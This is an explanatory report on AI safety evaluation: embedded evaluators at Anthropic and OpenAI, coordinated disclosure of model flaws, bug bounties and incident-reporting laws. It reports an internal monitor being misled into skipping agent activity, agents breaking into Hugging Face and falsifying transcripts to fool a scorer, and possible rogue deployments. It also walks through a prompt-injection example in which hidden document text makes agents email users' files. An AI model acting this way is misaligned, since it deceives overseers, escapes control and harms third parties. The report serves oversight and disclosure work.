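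Evaluators who work inside an AI company can also find faults that they would struggle to see from outside. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

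Embedded evaluators learn more secrets, some by accident. *Embedded Assessments* suggests borrowing rules from other fields, such as the one-year wait before certain senior American bank examiners can take paid work from a bank they have supervised. An evaluator under such a rule might pose less risk than an employee who can leave for a competitor. To protect users' privacy, developers could have evaluators study customers' conversations in a closed environment where staff check material before it leaves. Researchers often study health records this way. Barring evaluators from this data is simpler, but it keeps them from learning how a model behaves in ordinary use.

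Developers may also fear that evaluators will discover something embarrassing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept this, since finding such things is the purpose of the work. They recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and that developers be able to redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. They also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Such a clause would undo much of the benefit of these protections, because a developer could publish the good assessments and abandon the bad ones. Unless the evaluator could disclose that it had started work, outsiders could not tell an abandoned assessment from one that never took place.

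### METR's Frontier Risk Report

To produce its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had to reach terms with four competing companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies used those models. One of the main conclusions, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

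METR wrote a private report for each company as well as the public one, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped it negotiate the agreements. METR explained in a thread, copied in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, that the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it used. So METR could draw on evidence no outsider had seen, but each company had a say over how much of its own evidence reached the public.

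Buck notes that the report omits some information about which company the evidence came from, and that METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the four. Readers can therefore see that the industry has a problem but not which company is worst, and no single company is held responsible. METR may have had to accept this to get all four to take part. Buck explains that comparisons help to pressure companies into behaving better, but they also make it riskier for a company to share its secrets.

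He uses the term "evidence-laundering" for conclusions that rest on facts the reader never sees, though he doesn't mean it as an accusation. An evaluator can avoid this by using only public evidence and marking down companies that disclose little, but a low score may then reflect secrecy more than danger. The website AI Lab Watch initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it, which made the rating less credible to some Google DeepMind staff.

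### The September pledges and Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

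Developers had previously kept much more control over what evaluators published. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said it reported outside findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". A contract seen by Reuters let a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of reporting by Reuters, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the August report on the Hugging Face break-in, though the investigators said their main conclusions had not changed.

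Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports and only redacted confidential information. The sources and the companies may be describing different times, because one of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

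A week later Anthropic announced terms with METR that came close to Amodei's pledge. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what was removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

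METR does not get customer data, legally privileged material or details of a model's architecture (its underlying design). Developers have good commercial reasons to hide a new architecture, but this exclusion could matter a great deal because some researchers fear that new designs will make models harder to understand and control. METR could still test whether a model's written reasoning was readable, but it might not learn that a planned design change would make that reasoning less readable.

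Other evaluators have much weaker rights than METR. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. A favourable report from the lowest tier deserves less weight than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

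Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. METR may see as much as an examiner does, but it is there because Anthropic invited it.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
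|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader assessment of monitoring depends on agreement about its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
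| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding success. It is sensible to examine this training because OpenAI found that its July agents had learned some of their bad behavior from it.

The agreements also allow much longer visits than before. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend about 500 working days on the assessment, compared with 18 for the three investigators who visited OpenAI in the summer. Apollo's team can question intermediate versions of models and examine code, training data and the rewards models received.

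Apollo's scope is narrower than its staffing suggests, because its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI залучить шістьох дослідників Apollo для оцінювання безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically impossible, risks security or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a refusal on security grounds was genuine. Apollo's main protection is that its reports will list the questions it could not assess.

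Publication involves a similar compromise. Apollo decides its own conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence supporting them. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and what readers can judge for themselves. It cannot publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These rights allow readers to discount a conclusion whose evidence is missing, but there may still be findings that nobody outside OpenAI and Apollo can check.

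OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names three benefits of outside assessment: validating safety claims, protecting against blind spots, and increasing transparency. Goodfire will mostly help protect against blind spots, and thezvi compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which suggests that it values its independence. But Goodfire's work will tell the public less about OpenAI than Apollo's will.

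Many safety researchers argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

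Both points are fair, but OpenAI's answer does not explain the gap between the promise and the agreements, since the company does not need an industry standard to know what access its own employees have. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six AI companies signed in September. The accord calls for independent assessments without specifying how evaluators should do them, so it is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge.

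Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although Amodei gave such checks as a main reason for embedding evaluators. Thezvi still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily.

### What METR asked for and what it got

METR published its own view of good terms in October, which allows a comparison between the two companies' offers and what an evaluator wanted. On 14 October it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Its alignment assessment proposal from the same month described a broad survey of misalignment, in which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

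| METR's request | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Private interviews with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Timely publication | No veto over findings | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Openness about redactions and limits | METR may dispute redactions publicly | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
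| Access like an employee's | Roughly equal to the risk assessment teams', without model architecture | For METR, model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run |
| A broad survey of misalignment | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices | For METR, one training run at first |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. This limits what METR can conclude. Evidence that a model learned to deceive its monitors in the largest run would be important, but finding none would not show that OpenAI's other models are safe. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example. Such incidents include monitoring failures and warnings that staff misread, which the records of a single training run may not reveal.

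Anthropic came much closer to meeting the requests, at least on paper. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR as saying that its report will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. That report will be a better test of the agreement than Anthropic's description of it. METR has already had to disclose a similar limitation in its work with OpenAI, which it said had redacted some of the findings of an earlier pilot.

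Private interviews may be the hardest request to satisfy, because employees have to believe that talking is safe. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers after investigating their contact with an outside safety researcher. The company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more.

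Without the evidence from the investigation, outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on its approved list. But if one of those people approaches Apollo first, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An employee could not use that route to report a problem without the company knowing.

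## Whom to tell about a failure, and when to publish

Unlike embedded evaluators, someone who finds a flaw in a released model usually has no prior agreement with the developer on what they can publish. They have to work out who can fix the flaw, whether the developer might suspend their account or sue them, and how long to wait before warning the public. Security researchers faced the same questions with ordinary software, and most settled on *coordinated disclosure*, which means first telling those who can fix a flaw and publishing later.

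### How coordinated disclosure works for software

The person who finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately, with enough detail to reproduce it, and sets a date for publication. The maker confirms the problem and writes a patch, and then one or both publish an advisory so that users know to install the patch. If the date passes without a patch, the finder normally publishes anyway. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps when a flaw affects several makers, generally allows 45 days.

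Keeping the flaw secret at first hides it from attackers while the maker works on a fix, and the publication deadline stops the maker from delaying indefinitely. Publication gives users a reason to install the patch and lets other makers check their own products for the same mistake. OpenAI's July message to JFrog about Artifactory was the first step in this process.

### Where AI failures differ

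A software exploit usually works every time under the same conditions and stops working after the patch. Longpre and colleagues point out in *FLARE-AI* that machine-learning models have no such clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. If a harmful answer appears once in twenty attempts, the developer may fail to reproduce it from an honest report, and a few clean attempts after a fix are weak evidence that the fix worked. Developers can also change a hosted model without telling users, so an outsider may not know whether a flaw has gone or the model has changed.

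A model failure may have no patch. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a model's behaviour comes from its training, and the developer may have to retrain the model or block the inputs it knows about. An attacker can then get around the block by rewording the input. According to Google's policy, fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and according to OpenAI's, some model problems "cannot be fixed directly" (both quoted in Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*). If a developer has published a model's weights, it can release a better version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

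Some attacks work on several developers' models. A developer that announces its own fix could therefore alert attackers to a weakness in its competitors' products. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the person who finds a flaw has to contact each developer.

Finally, some evidence is illegal to hold. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a researcher may commit a crime by saving the output or sending it to the developer, even though keeping complete records is normally good practice. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only the AI Incident Database's form included guidance on this. Google sends such reports to a separate legal channel.

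### Finding the right recipient

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, using data up to August 2025. They found no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among companies that provide models, only 8% lacked a channel, and about half mentioned AI problems.

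The survey in *FLARE-AI* suggests that having a reporting channel is not enough, because many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels, or which one suited a particular flaw. *FLARE-AI* covers 12 reporting systems from developers, security organisations and incident databases. Of these, 3 allow anonymous reports, 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations. Their forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they need to know this to decide what is urgent.

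Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. The *FLARE-AI* tool is meant to satisfy both. It requires only 6 fields and shows others, up to 30 in all, when earlier answers make them relevant. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read. When the reporter names the models, the tool suggests developers, coordinators and public databases to send the report to. The reporter can choose among them or download the report and send it themselves. Developers can receive the full technical details while public databases receive only what is safe to publish.

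If a reporter says that a case involves child sexual abuse material, the tool stops the normal submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities. Child safety organisations recommended sending the evidence to bodies such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and sending the developer a separate report without that evidence.

The tool does not store reports centrally, which avoids creating one obvious target for thieves, but each additional recipient still gets another copy that could leak. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found before, and their complaints about confusing terms and missing options led to improvements in the form. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads people to report more flaws. Longpre and colleagues leave that question, and the tool's effect on how reports are handled, to future research.

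### An example with three developers

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text in a shared document can make AI agents email the user's other files to a stranger. She runs the attack 50 times on each of three developers' agents, using her own accounts and invented files. It works 31 times on Developer A's agent, 19 times on B's and 42 times on C's. A and B host their own models, but C publishes its model's weights, so other companies run copies of it.

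She decides in advance that any of these events will trigger publication:

- all three developers have fixes that pass her tests
- 90 days have gone by
- attackers start using the flaw, or someone else publishes it

She gives all three developers the same date so that none of them exposes the others by announcing a fix early. The 90 days come from software practice, and the rest of the timetable is invented.

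| Day | Recipient | What the researcher shares | What she withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each developer | The hidden text, the results for its own agent, the model version, and how and where she used it | Logs from the other developers' agents |
| 0 | CERT/CC | The full report and her contacts at each developer | Nothing |
| 60 | Companies running C's model | Advice, through CERT/CC, to require the user's approval before an agent sends files | The hidden text |
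| 90 | The public and incident databases | The type of flaw, the test counts, the dates, each developer's response and advice for users | The hidden text |

Developer A confirms the flaw within three days. B replies that its agent is meant to follow text in documents. Companies often reject reports of AI flaws because they consider the behaviour intended, and Piao and colleagues found seven companies whose policies exclude expected model behaviour. C does not answer, so CERT/CC tries another contact there.

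On day 40, A tells the researcher that it has fixed the flaw. The original text now fails in all 100 runs, but a reworded version works in 27 of the next 100 because A has only blocked one wording. A then changes its agent so that it must get the user's approval before sending files to a new address. The researcher tries 300 more runs with new wordings, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the success rate for wordings of this kind is probably below 1%, though the test gives little evidence about other kinds of attack. B learns that A has accepted the same report and adds a similar approval step.

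C has not replied by day 90, so the researcher publishes. She withholds the hidden text because copies of C's model are still exposed, but she offers it to evaluators who want to check her results.

The plan would change if the attack had already exposed a real person's files, because that person would need to know immediately. If the flaw let users get instructions for a biological weapon, the researcher might never publish the method, just as GAO withheld its prompts.

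### Legal and technical safe harbours

Running hundreds of attacks on a commercial model may break its terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. The paper proposed two protections. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it promises not to suspend the researcher's account for that work. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, developers could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or give reasons for suspensions and hear appeals.

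The proposal also describes researchers choosing less sensitive topics and sharing their findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues, so they show that the fear was real but not how common it was. According to Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, the proposal's review of seven leading developers' policies found that none offered comprehensive protection.

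Legal promises have since become fairly common. In the data from Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mention AI have some kind of safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. These figures do not measure how much protection the clauses give.

Until May 2026, Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure policy was on the bug bounty platform HackerOne. In it, Anthropic promised not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The policy covered faults in Anthropic's websites and systems but excluded adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic welcomed jailbreak reports at a separate email address, but did not say that the legal promise covered them. It also did not promise in the policy to leave researchers' accounts open.

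Anthropic said it fully supported researchers' right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing. But its rules also told researchers to wait for its written notice, and set no deadline for giving it. A researcher who published before receiving notice could therefore lose the legal protection. The policy was more helpful for flaws that affect several companies. It asked researchers to report separately to each one, and Anthropic promised never to restrict disclosures about other companies' services.

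Anthropic has moved these reports to its public bug bounty, where jailbreaks and harmful content remain out of scope. It still directs reports of jailbreaks and harmful content to an email address and reserves the final decision on whether a researcher acted in good faith.

In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that comes closer to the 2024 proposal. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, and to support the researcher if someone else sues over authorised work. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, which should remove the usual grounds for suspending an account. The protection covers only systems the company owns or controls, so the researcher in the example would need three developers to adopt it.

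HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the AI version of its safe harbour. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but when Anthropic's old programme closed in May, HackerOne's record listed the programme under the older safe harbour for security research and left the entry for the AI version blank.

The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Developers can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and a test for bias or dangerous advice may not count as security research.

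### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty gives researchers a reason to report privately. But Piao and colleagues found that of the 11 AI companies whose policies mentioned jailbreaks, only 3 accepted them as vulnerabilities. Of the policies that mentioned model extraction, the theft of a model through its answers, 90% accepted reports of it. Companies may accept these reports because theft is easier to define, but theft also threatens their own property.

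Anthropic and OpenAI run separate programmes for some of the most dangerous jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) seeks *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a wide range of prompts, and tests them on harmful questions about biology. OpenAI has doubled the top reward in its similar private programme. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty that is mainly about agents and excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reports a maximum reward of $7,500 for this bounty.

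| Programme | What earns a reward | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | A universal jailbreak that defeats a biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | A new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed answers about biological threats | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways round account restrictions | $7,500 |

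Anthropic requires participants in its programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it. Secrecy makes sense for a method that helps people to make biological weapons. But the agreement also covers details of the safeguards and any other information about the programme. A participant who found a safeguard easy to defeat could not warn the public without permission, even if they kept the method secret. For faults in its software, Anthropic asked only to coordinate the timing of disclosure.

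OpenAI's public bounty accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold keeps reviewers from spending time on flukes, and reviewing takes a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 reports in the OLMo competition to a small peer review. But the threshold also excludes an attack that works 20% of the time. Such an attack has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and an attacker may be able to try it on thousands of people.

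It can also be hard to tell whether an attack meets the threshold. In the example above, the attack worked on Developer A's agent in 62% of 50 runs and on B's in 38%. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 48–74% for A and 26–52% for B, so either agent's true rate could be on the other side of 50%. A researcher might earn a reward for reporting one result and nothing for the other largely by luck.

### Publishing early or waiting

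The main argument for waiting is that publication can help attackers. This worry is often greater for AI than for software, because someone can copy a published jailbreak into a chat window without any technical skill. If the developer has no complete fix, keeping the method secret may be one of the few protections available.

A developer can ignore a private report. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues warned the makers of several commercial language models that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could disrupt the models. They received little response, and most of the makers did not fix the problem at the time. Policies that mention AI are more likely than others to include a commitment on response times (65% compared with 31%), but a prompt acknowledgement does not guarantee a fix.

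The best-known evidence that publicity speeds up fixes comes from software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to study how quickly companies released patches. It found that disclosure made a company that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For example, a company with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would have an even chance of releasing it within about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, that would fall to about 27 days.

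The study was observational, so some of the difference could reflect which vulnerabilities became public. Its basic explanation, that companies respond to pressure from customers and the press, should still apply to AI developers. But the study measured the release of patches, and an AI developer under pressure could release a fix that blocks only one wording, as Developer A did at first.

Publishing a failure after it is fixed is safer for a hosted model than for most software, because the developer can update the model for everyone at once, while software users remain exposed until they install a patch. It can be more dangerous for a model with public weights, because attackers can keep using the old version indefinitely.

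The evidence from software supports a firm deadline for flaws that developers can fix, particularly in hosted models. It gives much weaker support for publishing the full method of a jailbreak that nobody can fix. In that case, a researcher can still publish the type of flaw, how often the attack works and when the developer learned of it. Publishing these details informs customers of the risk and puts some pressure on the developer, though we can't tell from Arora and colleagues' result how much pressure a warning without the method would create.

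The wait should also depend on how much damage the flaw could do, but developers and researchers have no common way to measure this. Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has proposed one for discussion. In the meantime, developers' own rules give some indication of how serious they consider a flaw. One reason Google gives for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. If a developer rejects a report because the flaw does too little harm, it has a weak case for asking the researcher to keep the flaw secret.

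## Reports and audits required by law

The disclosure practices described so far are voluntary, but some laws require the largest developers to report serious incidents. The European Union has required this since August 2025 and California since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will require it from 1 January 2027. Lawmakers have used three measures: mandatory incident reporting by developers, channels for outsiders to report incidents, and mandatory outside audits.

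### What developers must report

California's SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Any of these events counts:

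- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

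A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, nuclear or similar weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

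New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two. For incident reports, the main differences are shorter deadlines and higher fines.

The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. Its duty to report serious incidents applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

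| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Cal OES, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
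| Illinois, SB 315 | Much as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

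None of these laws requires a developer to publish its incident report. The fines also differ far more than they appear to in the table. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times Illinois's maximum fine for a repeat violation. California's fine applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller ones have the same duty to report, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

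### Whether the July break-in was reportable

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, and most ran on an unreleased model. Those facts alone would not exempt the incident from reporting under California's SB 53. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not it has been released, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

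The larger obstacle is the level of harm. The break-in was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which SB 53 lists as a kind of conduct it covers, but nobody was hurt and no account suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. Only the clause on deception might still apply.

California's AI law excludes evaluations only in its deception clause, and only if they are designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes this kind of evaluation.

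A lawyer could therefore argue that the agents' falsified transcripts made the incident reportable. OpenAI would have reasonable counterarguments. The altered commands that investigators found were obvious trials, and the agents meant to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as monitoring. The state would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

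Cal OES did not think the law applied. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their evidence of falsified transcripts, so his answer may not have taken it into account. But a spokesperson later defended the law's narrow scope, saying SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

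The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and their similar definitions would probably have led to the same result. New York's legislature had originally passed a broader version, which covered a model acting on its own without a user's request if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that it had nothing to report. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar clause. Scott Wiener, who sponsored that bill and also wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed the SB 1047 clause would have covered the break-in.

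The answer under EU law is less certain. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, which might exclude the research model. But the European Commission's guidelines treat a general-purpose model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, and the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. OpenAI could also argue that entering Hugging Face's systems caused none of the harms the Act lists.

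The Code of Practice is a better fit because its reporting deadlines explicitly cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. A signatory must make its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so its report was due by 25 July if the break-in was serious enough. The Commission could not yet have fined the company for missing that date, because its power to enforce these duties began on 2 August.

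In August OpenAI asked California to close the gap by extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It also wanted the law to treat as serious any conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This wording would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the agents' posts on the German wiki, which did not obviously expose anything confidential. The public could therefore still depend on outsiders to report some of the stranger failures.

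### Whether anyone filed a report

No report to California about the July break-in has become public. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. This does not show that it filed anything under SB 53. It is also unclear whether the unnamed authorities included the EU's AI Office, whose incident reports are normally confidential.

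SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the absence of a public report is little evidence that none was filed. Cal OES can share the reports with legislators and the governor, but those copies may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025).

The public may learn more from an annual report that Cal OES must send to the legislature. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the report as due on 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymised totals, but so few companies train frontier models that even a total could identify one of them. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. A report with little in it could therefore mean that few incidents happened, that developers reported few of them, or that Cal OES withheld the details.

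California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the break-in. He can sue a large developer for failing to report an incident or for breaking its own published safety framework, so the investigation could lead to a lawsuit even if the break-in did not have to be reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

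### How outsiders can report

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California too. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that accepts confidential reports from them and from developers. Under SB 53, the reporting system must cover four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short description in plain language
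- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

An outsider will often struggle with the second and fourth items. Hugging Face could have reported the attack in mid-July without knowing whose model was responsible, but it would have had to explain why a break-in with no injuries met the legal definition.

Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. Its annual report covers only incidents it has reviewed, so it could omit incidents that only the public reported. The Act does not require Cal OES to reply to members of the public who submit reports. It also does not stop anyone from publishing their own account, so the portal can supplement public disclosure.

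Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents have stronger rights. Developers cannot retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act if they have reasonable cause. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not conversations with an outside researcher like those that preceded the dismissals at OpenAI.

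SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Nor does it require them to report, since only the developer has that duty. SB 53 did not require Irregular, for example, to tell the state about its clients' break-ins, and would not have protected it if a client had dropped it for doing so.

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts that can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel can also issue an alert if it thinks a model meets the conditions for systemic risk and should face stricter duties. In each alert, the panel must describe the facts and give its reasons.

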